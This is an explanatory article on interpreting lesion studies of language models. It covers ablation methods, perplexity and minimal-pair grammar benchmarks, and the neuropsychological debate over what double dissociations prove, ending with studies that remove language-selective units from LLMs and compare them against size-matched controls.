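# Double dissociation and perplexity-matched ablation in language models

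## Ablation, perplexity and dissociation

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To learn which parts of the network serve which ability, researchers often borrow a method from neuropsychology, the study of how brain damage affects the mind. They disable some of the model's internal units, which is called ablation or lesioning, and test what the model can still do.

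The result of an ablation can be hard to interpret. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) altered about 1% of the units in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Its accuracy on a grammar test fell from 84.4% to 55.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The same change also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text and lowered its scores by several points on most of the tests of science, reading and common sense that the researchers ran. These scores alone don't show whether the altered units serve grammar in particular. Serious damage of any kind makes a network worse at many things, and grammar could be one of the first to suffer, so equal damage elsewhere might have produced the same errors.

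Kong and colleagues responded by lesioning a second set of units and testing other abilities. They reported a double dissociation, in which one lesion mainly harms one ability and the other lesion mainly harms another. To judge such a claim, a reader needs to know what a unit is, how researchers remove it, and how they measure the damage.

### Neurons and activation functions

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer has two main parts: an attention mechanism, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP block (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. The block receives a vector x, the model's internal description of one token in its context. In GPT-2-style models, such as the Pythia family, it computes

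y = D · GELU(U · x)

where U and D are matrices of learned weights. Multiplying x by U gives a long list of numbers, the pre-activations. The activation function, here GELU, transforms each number separately, and D turns the transformed list back into a vector of the original size.

A neuron, in this setting, is one entry in that list. Its pre-activation is its value before the activation function, and its activation h is the value after it. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of protein language models, *Induction Meets Biology* (2026)

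 writes the block's output as a sum with one term per neuron:

y = h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + h₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed vector, one column of D, so ablating a neuron changes only one term of the sum in that block. Every later layer, however, receives a changed input.

Newer models mostly use a gated version, which *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) introduced:

y = D · (SiLU(G · x) ⊙ (U · x))

The sign ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) names Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models with this design. A neuron's pre-activation g is its entry of G · x, and its activation is SiLU(g) times the matching entry of U · x. Because SiLU(0) is 0, setting g to zero makes the activation zero, whatever the other factor is.

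The activation function affects what a lesion can remove. The older ReLU function is max(z, 0), so it turns every negative pre-activation into zero. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, defined GELU as z · Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. SiLU is z · σ(z), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. Both are smooth and give nonzero outputs for negative pre-activations. For a pre-activation of −1, ReLU gives 0, GELU about −0.16 and SiLU about −0.27. For −3, the results are 0, −0.004 and −0.14. A GELU or SiLU neuron can thus give different outputs for two inputs even when both pre-activations are negative. Kong and colleagues lesioned this negative range by setting the chosen neurons' negative pre-activations to zero and leaving the positive ones unchanged.

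### Three kinds of ablation

A network has no built-in "off" value for a neuron, so every ablation has to write some number in place of the real one. If h(x) is the neuron's value on input x, the three common replacements are:

- zero ablation: h(x) → 0
- mean ablation: h(x) → the average of h over a reference set of texts
- counterfactual ablation: h(x) → h(x*), where x* is a contrasting input

Suppose a neuron's average value is 2.0 and its value on the current input is 2.5. Mean ablation sets the value to 2.0, removing only the 0.5 specific to this input. Zero ablation removes the whole 2.5, including a constant that later layers depend on. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider mean ablation slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for a neuron.

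They prefer contrasting inputs because these let an experimenter choose what to remove. For example, if the prompt is "The Colosseum is in", replacing its activations with those from "The Louvre is in" disturbs the components that handle the landmark. Using activations from the Italian version of the prompt instead disturbs the components that handle the language, and may leave recall of the fact intact. To test verb agreement, one could run the model on "The author" and insert the activations from "The authors". This would change only, or almost only, the information about number.

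As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out, mean ablation deletes the information that varies across the reference set and preserves whatever is constant, which can include generic grammar processing. This is useful for many purposes, but it is a drawback when studying grammar, because an average over well-formed English sentences may leave part of the grammar processing in place.

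The choice of replacement value also affects the apparent size of the damage. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two causes of harm. Deletion removes the information that the component carried, while spoofing feeds later layers misleading or incoherent information through the replacement value. To reduce spoofing, they searched for the constant that hurts performance least. They tested this on GPT-2 small, which had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much harm as zero and 33.0% as much as the mean. On that task, then, most of the harm from zero ablation came from the replacement value. The components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, so the proportions for single neurons could be quite different.

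Large lesions may be more sensitive to the choice of replacement value than small ones. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) removed a set of important components and found that the measured effect varied by only seven percentage points between zero, mean and resampled values (values from a different, randomly chosen input). When it kept those components and replaced everything else, the model's prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and in 3% with resampled values. This is a reason for caution when comparing a small lesion with a very large one, even if both use the same replacement.

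### Perplexity

The usual measure of general damage is perplexity, which summarises how well a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(token | preceding tokens) )

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the tokens that actually occur. Lower is better. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

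The table gives invented probabilities for the four tokens of "The author laughs." in an intact model and after two different lesions.

| Token | Intact | Lesion A | Lesion B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| author | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| laughs | 1/8 | 1/128 | 1/16 |
| . | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Perplexity | 4 | 8 | 8 |

For the intact model, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 2.08 and 1.39. Their average is 1.39, and exp(1.39) is 4. Lesion A raises the third term to 4.85 and leaves the others unchanged, which raises the average to 2.08 and the perplexity to 8. Lesion B halves every probability, which also gives a perplexity of 8. Perplexity therefore doesn't distinguish severe damage to the prediction of the verb from slight damage to every prediction.

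In *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Marvin and Linzen (2018) object that perplexity mixes a model's success at syntax with its success at meaning and common word combinations. Most sentences are grammatically simple, so syntax contributes little to the score. They cite an earlier comparison in which the model with somewhat better perplexity made three times as many errors on difficult cases of subject-verb agreement.

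### Scoring grammar and other abilities

Grammar benchmarks avoid this problem by using minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in one relevant feature. One pair from Marvin and Linzen is "The author laughs" and "The author laugh". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Their benchmark, TSE (Targeted Syntactic Evaluation), has about 350,000 pairs covering three phenomena: subject-verb agreement, reflexive pronouns such as "himself", and words such as "ever" that normally need a negation.

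BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), is broader. It covers 12 linguistic phenomena with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, generated from templates that linguists wrote. Individual human annotators agreed with the intended answer 88.6% of the time, and their majority vote agreed 96.4% of the time. Chance accuracy is 50% on both benchmarks.

Kong and colleagues score a sentence by its total log-probability, the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. In the invented example, the intact model gives "laughs" a probability of 1/8 and "laugh" 1/64 after "The author", and the full stop is equally likely after either verb. The model passes because "laughs" is more probable. If lesion A raises "laugh" to 1/32 and lowers "laughs" to 1/128, the model fails. If lesion B halves both probabilities, their order stays the same and the model still passes.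 Two lesions with equal perplexity can therefore have opposite results on a minimal pair.

This kind of score records only which sentence the model preferred, so a lesion that weakens the preference without reversing it doesn't change the accuracy. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) uses log-probability per token, which can favor a different sentence than total log-probability does when the two sentences have different numbers of tokens. The total also includes words after the critical verb, and Warstadt and colleagues found that for one model, Transformer-XL, these words often reversed a preference that had been correct up to that point. The scoring methods they compared gave similar results when averaged over many phenomena. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) finds that BLiMP's templates often produce implausible sentences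 with little structural variety.

To test abilities other than grammar, researchers mostly use multiple-choice benchmarks. Kong and colleagues ran eight, including ARC (school science), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation). Given a question or context, the model ranks the possible answers, which may differ in many words and in length. The chance level depends on the number of options, so it is 50% for BoolQ and 25% for HellaSwag, which has four.

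Drops in accuracy are awkward to compare across tests with different chance levels. A model that falls from 85% to 75% on a two-option test loses 10 of the 35 points that separated it from guessing. A model with the same fall on a four-option test loses 10 of 60.

### Single and double dissociation

With two lesions and two tests, the results fit in a small table. These scores are invented, in per cent correct.

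| | Grammar | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 85 | 80 |
| Lesion A | 60 | 75 |
| Lesion B | 82 | 62 |

Lesion A on its own gives a single dissociation, meaning it impairs one task much more than another. It lowers the grammar score by 25 points and the reasoning score by 5. The grammar test might just be more sensitive to damage, in which case any lesion of that severity would give the same result.

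Lesion B shows the reverse pattern, lowering grammar by 3 points and reasoning by 18. Together the two lesions form a double dissociation, since each mainly impairs a different task. A difference in fragility alone would not easily produce this result, but neuropsychologists have long disputed how much more one can infer from it.

The table also shows a crossover, a form of double dissociation in which the model scores lower after lesion A than after lesion B on one task and higher on the other. Here it scores 60 after lesion A and 82 after lesion B on grammar, but 75 and 62 on reasoning. Some double dissociations have no crossover. If the model had scored 58 on grammar and 40 on reasoning after lesion B, that lesion would still have harmed reasoning more than grammar, but both scores would have been lower than after lesion A, perhaps because lesion B was more severe. A crossover also lets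 us compare the lesions within each test, without deciding how many points of grammar equal a point of reasoning.

Units are specialised for a capability, in the sense that matters here, if they matter more for it than other units do after one has allowed for general degradation, the loss that follows from the severity of the damage wherever it falls. As a formula, for grammar:

excess loss = (loss after the target lesion) − (loss after an equally severe control lesion)

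The target lesion removes the units being tested, and the control lesion removes others. If A is the target and B the control, the excess loss is 25 − 3 = 22 points on grammar and 5 − 18 = −13 on reasoning. This comparison depends on what "equally severe" means. A size-matched control removes the same number of units as the target lesion, while a perplexity-matched control removes units until perplexity rises by the same amount. The definition is also relative, so units can meet it and still contribute to reasoning, and grammar can still depend on many units outside the group.

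## What double dissociations prove about patients with brain damage

Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955 to separate the specific effects of brain damage from its general effects. Researchers face the same problem when they lesion a language model. Teuber's example was visual discrimination, the ability to tell one visual pattern from another, which suffers after lesions of both temporal lobes. The philosopher Martin Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, finds two questions in Teuber's discussion: whether other parts of the brain also serve visual discrimination, and whether the temporal lobes serve anything else.

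Teuber drew on Karl Lashley's experiments with brain lesions in rats. The rats lost a learned habit of telling bright from dark only when Lashley destroyed one particular area of the cortex, but they lost the habit of running a maze when he destroyed any area of that size. Lashley also reported that the loss of more than 15% of the cortex, in any location, seriously disturbed the habit of running a complex maze, while the habit of running a simpler maze survived the loss of as much as 50%. Teuber suggested that a large lesion might have both a specific effect that depends on its location and a general effect that perhaps depends on its size.

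Temporal lesions might impair vision and spare touch only because vision is more vulnerable to temporal damage. Teuber therefore asked for a second lesion, at a different site, that impairs touch and spares vision. If vision were just the more fragile ability, no lesion should harm touch alone. He called this pattern "conclusive proof" of specificity. Lawrence Weiskrantz objected in 1968 that the conclusion did not follow logically, and later described the inference as a pragmatic argument, no less valuable for being one.

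### Two patients with opposite memory losses

From the 1960s, cognitive neuropsychologists used patients to test theories of the mind and were less interested in where the damage was. They usually leave out Teuber's requirement that the lesions be in different sites, and define a double dissociation as one patient who is normal on task 1 and impaired on task 2, and another with the reverse pattern.

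The patients HM and KF are a classic example of a double dissociation. Surgeons removed parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of HM's brain. Afterwards he could not commit new events to long-term memory, but he could still repeat six digits in order and five in reverse, so his short-term memory was intact. KF had damage to the left parietal lobe after a severe head injury. When he heard two digits, he could recall only the first, yet he learned new pairs of words as well as healthy people do.

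According to the leading theory of the time, information must pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. HM fitted this theory, because long-term storage could need everything that short-term storage needs plus something more, and he could have lost only the extra part. KF did not fit it, and Tim Shallice, who later studied KF with Elizabeth Warrington, recalled telling her that such a patient was "theoretically impossible" when she first suggested one. The case led psychologists towards models in which information can reach long-term memory without passing through the short-term store for spoken material.

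KF's results alone counted against the theory, because under that theory one ability depended on the other. But they could also have meant that repeating digits is simply more fragile than learning word pairs. HM's results count against that explanation, because he had the opposite loss.

### Logic without language

A study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has the same structure as the case of KF without HM. In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested two people with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. Both had extensive damage to the left hemisphere's language areas and scored at or below chance on tests of understanding spoken and written sentences.

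The researchers gave the patients two kinds of puzzle that need no words. In one, they had to find the rule that turned one list of numbers into another. For example, [5, 7] becomes [7, 5, 7], and [6, 8] becomes [8, 6, 8]. In the other, they chose the geometric pattern that completed a grid. The patients scored 26 and 25 out of 30 on the grids. According to PsyPost's *Neuroscientists reveal that logical reasoning does not require language*, they solved 76% and 98% of the number problems, about as many as healthy controls did. They could even use gestures or a sketch to convey the rules they had found, as Michalowski (2026) reports in *Separating logic and language*.

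Both patients lost language and kept logic, which is a single dissociation. A double dissociation would also require a patient who understands sentences normally but fails the puzzles. Without such a patient, the scores could be explained by a single resource that both tasks use but language needs more of. That explanation is less plausible than usual here, because healthy adults presumably find simple sentences easier than the puzzles. But brain damage could still easily disrupt a task that healthy people find easy.

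Kean and colleagues also scanned healthy adults and found that the language areas responded little or not at all to the demands of the logic tasks. Finding rules engaged a network that takes part in many demanding tasks, while deduction engaged areas outside both that network and the language areas. These scans support the claim that language and logic rely on different areas, but they don't complete the double dissociation, because activity in an area during a task doesn't establish that the task would fail without it.

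The two patients solved these puzzles without intact language, so adults don't need intact language to solve them. We can conclude this without studying a second kind of patient, whose language is intact but who fails the puzzles. The conclusion applies to adults who had language before their injury, and the researchers leave open whether children need language to learn to reason.

### The resource argument

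In *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* (1988), Shallice examined what a second patient adds. He imagined a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are harder to read, so this result doesn't show that the brain has separate systems for common and rare words. Shallice called such a result a resource artefact.

In this argument, a resource is anything a system needs for its work and loses through damage, such as intact connections. The only assumption about a patient's scores is that they never rise as the resource shrinks. They may fall at different rates on different tasks. Here is an invented example with one resource and two tasks.

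| Resource left (%) | Score on task 1 | Score on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 70 | 95 | 70 |
| 40 | 10 | 40 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

On a graph with the resource on the horizontal axis, the line for task 2 is a straight slope. The line for task 1 stays high as the resource falls from 100 to 70, drops steeply between 70 and 40, crossing the line for task 2, and then stays at the bottom.

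Suppose both tasks depend on a single resource, and patient A has 70% of it left while patient B has 40%. A scores 95 on task 1 and 70 on task 2. B scores 10 on task 1 and 40 on task 2. The loss of one resource can therefore look like a double dissociation, because each patient is much better at a different task. B's lower scores on both tasks are the sign that B has less of the same resource.

Now suppose patient C scores 60 on task 1 and 85 on task 2. The one-resource account fails in four steps:

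1. C scores below A on task 1 (60 against 95).
2. Scores never rise as the resource shrinks, so C must have less of the resource than A.
3. C should therefore score no higher than A on task 2.
4. C scores 85 on task 2 and A scores 70, which contradicts step 3.

No way of drawing the lines makes a single resource fit these scores, as long as neither score rises when the resource shrinks. C's lower score on task 1 would mean that C has less of the resource than the other patient, but C's higher score on task 2 would mean that C has more. This is the crossover described in the previous section. To rule out a single-resource explanation, a researcher has to compare the two patients with each other on each task, not just compare each patient's two scores.

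Even the traditional definition, with each patient normal on one task and impaired on the other, doesn't always give a useful crossover. If the cut-off for normal performance is 85, one patient can count as normal with 86 and another as impaired with 84. Davies therefore follows Shallice in asking for a statistically significant difference between the patients on each task, with the two differences in opposite directions.

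The argument also assumes that the same lines apply to both patients. Before their injuries, C might have been much better than A at task 2. Neuropsychologists therefore assume that all healthy people share the same mental components, although individuals may differ in how well each works. Researchers who lesion a language model can instead apply both lesions to copies of the same network and test the intact network first.

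### Plaut's reading network

In *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995), David Plaut tested whether a crossover that rules out a single resource also shows that each task has its own module, a component that does one job somewhat independently of the rest. He lesioned an artificial neural network that read words aloud and compared how well it read concrete and abstract words.

He based it on the networks that Plaut and Shallice (1993) had built to imitate deep dyslexia. People with this disorder misread words as others with a related meaning, for example reading "daughter" as "sister". They also typically have more trouble with abstract words than with concrete ones. Warrington had described a patient who had more trouble with concrete words, which completed the double dissociation.

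The relevant part of the network worked in two stages. First, units representing letters sent signals through a layer of hidden units to units representing features of meaning, such as "has legs" or "made of wood". This feedforward pathway produced a rough version of the word's meaning. The meaning units then exchanged signals with a group of clean-up units, and this recurrent pathway adjusted the rough version until it matched a meaning the network had learned. Networks of this kind are called attractor networks because their activity settles into learned patterns.

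Both pathways handled every word. Plaut's lesions nevertheless had different effects:

- When he removed 20% of the connections from the letter units to the hidden units, the network became much worse at abstract words and kept more of its ability with concrete ones.
- When he removed 70% of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, the network became worse at concrete words than at abstract ones.

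The difference arose because the meanings of concrete words had more features, which tended to occur together. The network therefore learned stronger attractors for these words. After damage to the feedforward pathway, the clean-up units could often repair a poor first version of a concrete word, but they helped less with abstract words. McClelland and Lupyan explain in *Commentary on Thomas* that concrete words used the recurrent connections more effectively and depended less on the feedforward ones, so damage to the recurrent connections hurt concrete words more.

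Plaut's result shows that a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words doesn't imply a separate module for each. It doesn't refute the resource argument, because the network had two pathways that could be damaged separately. Someone who had seen only the scores could have correctly inferred that the lesions damaged different things, but would have been wrong to conclude that one was for concrete words and the other for abstract words.

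Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) point out in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* that each of Plaut's lesion sites mainly produced one kind of deficit, but random damage at either site could produce both kinds. They repeated the test in a simpler network, in which 51 letter units connected directly to 113 meaning units and the meaning units connected to one another. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at one site.

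Damage to the connections between letters and meanings usually harmed abstract words more, but at every level of damage some networks did worse with concrete words. Damage to the connections among the meaning units produced only deficits with concrete words. Malharin and colleagues count the first result as a double dissociation within a single set of connections. But their test was lenient, because it required only that some networks do better with concrete words and others with abstract words, by any margin.

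Davies and Max Coltheart, a leading defender of the method, reply to Plaut that neuropsychologists never had a rule for deducing modules from double dissociations. They infer the best available explanation, as other scientists do, and a network like Plaut's adds another explanation to compare. Shallice himself complained in 1988 that colleagues had begun to treat a dissociation as logical proof of separate subsystems. Shallice, Glasspool and Houghton (1995) also rejected the worry that studying patients would reveal little about networks without strict modules, and discussed two network models of spelling in which the boundaries between modules are blurred.

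This reply is persuasive, but it is a substantial concession. If a double dissociation is only one piece of evidence among many, the case for modules also depends on how well rival explanations account for the rest of the evidence.

### Dissociations by chance

Plaut's main comparison was between lesions in different places. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (1998) asked whether random lesions spread through one network could also produce a double dissociation. They trained networks to turn nouns into plurals and verbs into past tenses. Each network had 130 input units, 200 hidden units and 160 output units, and used the same connections for regular words such as "house" and irregular ones such as "mouse".

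They then made 1,065 copies of one trained network and removed a random 3% of the connections from each. These lesions matched in size, in the previous section's terms, but the scores still varied widely and formed a rough bell curve. Some copies kept most of their regular verbs and lost many irregular nouns, while others did the reverse. Juola and Plunkett concluded that a double dissociation can be two cases from opposite ends of a random distribution. A neurologist who writes up only the most striking patients would tend to find such pairs.

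The small number of irregular nouns probably caused some of the spread. The intact network got only 20 of the 26 right, and the researchers expressed later scores as a percentage of this baseline, so each word changed the score by five percentage points. They had also chosen an early stage of training, when they expected the network to be most sensitive to damage. Some damaged copies scored higher than the intact network on a class of words, which contradicts the resource argument's assumption that damage never raises a score.

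Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow followed this up in 2006 with a better-trained network and 13,720 random lesions, each removing 1% of the connections. Davies reports the results for a strict definition of dissociation, which required a network to keep at least 95% of its baseline performance on one class of words and no more than 50% on the other. By this definition, 126 networks kept the regular verbs and lost the irregular ones, while only one showed the reverse.

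Davies uses these figures to answer the objection. They imply that a single-route network would produce a double dissociation about 1.3 times in a million. The arithmetic fits the chance of picking two damaged networks at random and getting one of the 126 together with the one exception:

2 × (126/13,720) × (1/13,720) ≈ 0.0000013

The next step is to ask how often a network with two routes would do so. Bayes' theorem turns the comparison into a change in the odds:

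odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence with two routes ÷ chance of the evidence with one route)

If two-route networks gave a double dissociation 13 times in a million, for instance, the evidence would multiply the odds in favour of two routes by ten. Odds of 1 to 20 would become 1 to 2, so one route would still be twice as likely as two. Nobody had measured the rate for two-route networks, so Davies could show how to weigh the evidence but not how strong it was.

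The small probability also applies only to a pair chosen at random. The 13,720 damaged networks form about 94 million pairs, and 126 of these are double dissociations on the strict definition, so someone who searched every pair would be certain to find one. A published pair of patients is hard to interpret because readers seldom know how many other patients the researchers examined.

More cases would help, because a two-route system has no obvious reason to produce one deficit a hundred times as often as the other. Knowing where the damage is also helps. Plunkett and Bandelow accept that a double dissociation is stronger evidence when the two lesions don't overlap, a condition that Teuber included and later researchers dropped. In a language model, the researcher knows exactly which units a lesion removed and can repeat the control with new random choices.

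### The charge of circularity

Van Orden, Pennington and Stone (2001), in *What do double dissociations prove?*, argue that the search for dissociations assumes that modules exist. A researcher looks for a pure case, a patient with one deficit and no other problem that could explain it. But deciding which other problems would disqualify a patient requires a theory of which modules exist. Competing theories give different answers, so Van Orden and colleagues argue that researchers keep looking for ever purer cases without agreeing on what a pure case is.

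Reading was their main example, and the dispute over phonological dyslexia illustrates the problem. People with this disorder can read familiar words but struggle with invented ones such as "slint". Coltheart's theory attributes this to damage to a route that converts letters into sounds by rule. Other researchers proposed that these patients have a more general problem with the sounds of speech. Coltheart responded by citing patients who had the reading problem but no general problem with speech sounds. Under his theory these were the pure cases, and they mattered because the rival theory had changed what researchers needed to exclude.

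Davies lists modularity among the assumptions of cognitive neuropsychology, along with the assumption that damage removes components without creating new ones. Such an assumption is harmless if the evidence can still go against particular theories, as it did in KF's case. Shallice had thought such a patient impossible, and psychologists changed their theory of memory because of KF. But both the old theory and its replacement divided memory into components, so the case could not test whether memory has components at all. Van Orden and colleagues have a point on that wider question, because no patient can count against modularity if researchers may add a module to explain every awkward case.

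Network theories can have the same problem. In a later model by Plaut and colleagues, readers can pronounce a word directly from its letters or through its meaning. This model has to explain why some patients with damaged knowledge of meanings still read irregular words well. Its supporters suggest that those patients relied less on meaning before their injury. Coltheart called this explanation circular and unfalsifiable, because nobody had measured how the patients read beforehand.

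### State-trace analysis

John Dunn and Kim Kirsner asked how little one has to assume. They addressed this question in a 1988 framework and returned to it in *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (2003). The framework rests on a pattern called reversed association, which researchers can look for with state-trace analysis. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, praised the framework for clarifying what "double dissociation" could mean.

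The method plots the score on task 1 against the score on task 2, with one point for each patient or condition. If both scores depend on a single quantity, and neither score falls as that quantity grows, all the points must lie on one line that never turns downwards. The rows of the resource table give the points (0, 10), (10, 40), (95, 70) and (100, 100), which lie on such a line because both scores rise from each point to the next. No such line can pass through both patient A, at (95, 70), and patient C, at (60, 85).

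A single quantity could still explain a double dissociation, but only if it helps one task and harms the other, as a more cautious way of answering could improve accuracy and reduce speed. A single falling line could then pass through points A and C. Reversed association rules out this explanation by adding a third point. The two scores must rise together between one pair of points and move in opposite directions between another pair, so neither a rising line nor a falling line can pass through all three.

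The invented scores for a language model in the previous section have this pattern. The intact model scores 85 on grammar and 80 on reasoning. The scores are 60 and 75 after lesion A, and 82 and 62 after lesion B. From lesion A to the intact model, both scores rise. From lesion A to lesion B, grammar rises and reasoning falls. If reasoning is plotted against grammar, no curve that only rises or only falls passes through all three points, so the scores must depend on at least two quantities. The argument works even if each lesion harms both tasks, but as with any crossover, the differences have to be larger than measurement error.

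A "quantity" here could be the condition of a module, the number of connections in a pathway, or the strength of one kind of signal. A double dissociation shows that there is more than one such quantity, but it does not show what they are or whether each belongs to a separate part of the system.

It also depends on each score moving in only one direction as the quantity changes. Davies describes a network built by Christopher Kello and colleagues that violates this condition. They trained it with the strength of the input to its hidden units fixed, then changed that strength. The network handled new items better than exceptions to the rules when the input was weaker, and the reverse when it was stronger. Changing one parameter was thus enough to produce a double dissociation. If a score peaks at a middle setting, both the resource argument and state-trace analysis can fail.

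### Two kinds of damage or two modules

A convincing crossover supports the claim that more than one thing was damaged. It doesn't show that the system has a separate module for each task, because several other arrangements can produce the same scores. The tasks might share most of their components and differ in a few, or they might rely on the same two components to different degrees, as concrete and abstract words did in Plaut's network.

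A double dissociation might even occur in a system that isn't divided into components. Shallice's example was a pair of patients with blind spots in different parts of the visual field. One sees well at 9 degrees from the centre but not at 15, and the other has the reverse problem. They form a perfect double dissociation, but the damage is to two patches of the same visual map. It would be odd to call vision at 9 degrees and vision at 15 degrees separate modules, since the cells in both patches do the same kind of work.

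In *Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks*, Plaut connects the difficulty with a change in what researchers mean by the architecture of the mind. Researchers once meant a set of discrete components, each with its own function, and selective damage seemed a natural way to find them. In a network whose parts contribute to many tasks in different degrees, a lesion can reveal those differences even if the parts have no sharp boundary between them. Chater concludes that researchers need to assess each link between a deficit and a mental structure separately, together with other evidence. Chater and Ganis (1991) reached a similar view in *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* by lesioning a simple electrical system whose parts they knew.

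A researcher studying a language model may need only the weaker claim. Kong and colleagues looked for a crossover between a target lesion and its perplexity-matched control. If such a crossover held up across repeated controls, it would be good evidence of specialisation in the relative sense described in the previous section, but it would not establish that the model has a grammar module.

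## Language-selective units and controls of equal size

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, ablated single units in an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word and keeps a memory as it goes. They found a few units that carried grammatical number, which a model needs to choose between "laughs" and "laugh". The effect of ablating one unit is easy to compare with the effect of ablating any other, because researchers can test every unit in turn. Researchers who ablate a thousand units in a transformer can't test every other set of a thousand, so they compare against a few random sets of the same size, called size-matched controls.

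### A localizer for language

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, took their method of choosing units from brain imaging. Neuroscientists find a person's language areas with a localizer, in which the person reads sentences and lists of made-up words. They then pick out the parts of the brain that respond more to the sentences. Both conditions involve reading strings of letters, so the difference should reflect real words, grammar and meaning.

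AlKhamissi and colleagues gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 lists of 12 non-words, such as "ot momp vo detlerence frot mogs elibonce". Tokenizers split many words into several pieces, so the researchers cut each item to at most 12 tokens. They then recorded the size of every unit's activation at the last token, ignoring its sign, and ranked the units by Welch's t:

t = (mean on sentences − mean on non-words) / √(s₁²/240 + s₂²/240)

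where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations in the two conditions. Suppose one unit averages 3 on sentences and 2 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. Its t is about 11. Another unit averages 30 and 25, with a standard deviation of 20. The difference is five times as large, but t is only about 2.7, so this unit ranks far lower. The ranking favours units that separate the two conditions reliably. It doesn't measure how much the rest of the network depends on them, and for that the researchers needed lesions.

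A unit in this study is one entry in a layer's output vector, not a neuron inside the MLP block. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with vectors of 4,096 entries, so it has 131,072 units, and the top 1% is 1,310 of them. Each layer adds its results to the vector it receives, so an entry holds the sum of everything added to it so far. Setting the entry to zero erases that sum, although later layers can add to it again. Removing an MLP neuron removes only one term from one layer's contribution. A lesion of 1% of these units is therefore probably more severe than a lesion of 1% of the MLP neurons.

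### Removing the language units

The researchers removed between 0.125% and 1% of the units in ten models, starting with the most language-selective. As a control, they removed the same number of units chosen at random from the rest of the network and averaged the results of three draws. The table gives percentage accuracy on BLiMP for four of the models and the average of all ten.

| Model | Intact | Top 0.125% removed | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed |
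|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 83.4 | 81.6 | 74.9 | 81.6 |
| Gemma-2B | 81.1 | 56.3 | 51.6 | 72.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 84.8 | 81.4 | 51.4 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 81.9 | 79.6 | 67.2 | 81.7 |
| Average of ten models | 82.7 | 71.7 | 58.7 | 80.8 |

The pattern was similar on SyntaxGym, another grammar benchmark, where the average fell from 80.8% to 34.4% after lesions to the top 1% of units and to 78.0% after random lesions. On GLUE, a group of eight language tasks, the average fell from 56.5% to 41.3%, against 54.0% for the control. Scores fell sharply on judging whether a sentence is acceptable and whether it expresses a positive or negative opinion, but changed less on two tasks that involve drawing inferences from a text. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the less affected tasks may rely on other units.

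The ablated models' output suggests that they lost more than grammar. Given "The quick brown fox", every intact model continued with "jumps over the lazy dog". Without its top 1% of language units, Mistral 7B wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", and Llama 3.1 wrote "of An O of An O of". A model that produces such text has probably lost most of its ability to predict words, so it would do badly on BLiMP whether or not the missing units had a special role in grammar.

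The random control can't show whether the units are specialised for language. Random lesions lowered the models' BLiMP scores by 1.9 points on average, while target lesions lowered them by 23.9, a difference of 22 points. That difference would measure specialisation only if the two lesions were equally severe. The random lesions left most of the models almost unharmed, so they give very little information about how general degradation affects BLiMP scores, and comparing the target lesion with them is nearly the same as comparing it with no lesion. The control does rule out that losing any 1% of the units would severely damage a typical model.

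Gemma-2B is the exception, because random lesions impair it too. Removing a random 0.5% of its units had almost no effect, but removing a random 1% lowered its SyntaxGym score from 80.2% to 65.9% and its BLiMP score from 81.1% to 72.2%, averaged over three draws. Two harmless draws and a third that lowered SyntaxGym to about 37% and BLiMP to about 54% would produce these averages. Removing the top 0.25% of language units (92 units) gave almost exactly those scores, 36.6% and 54.5%. A random draw may therefore have hit one or more units that the whole model depends on. If such units exist, the localizer could have selected them too, and removing them would cause a severe language deficit even if they were not specialised for language.

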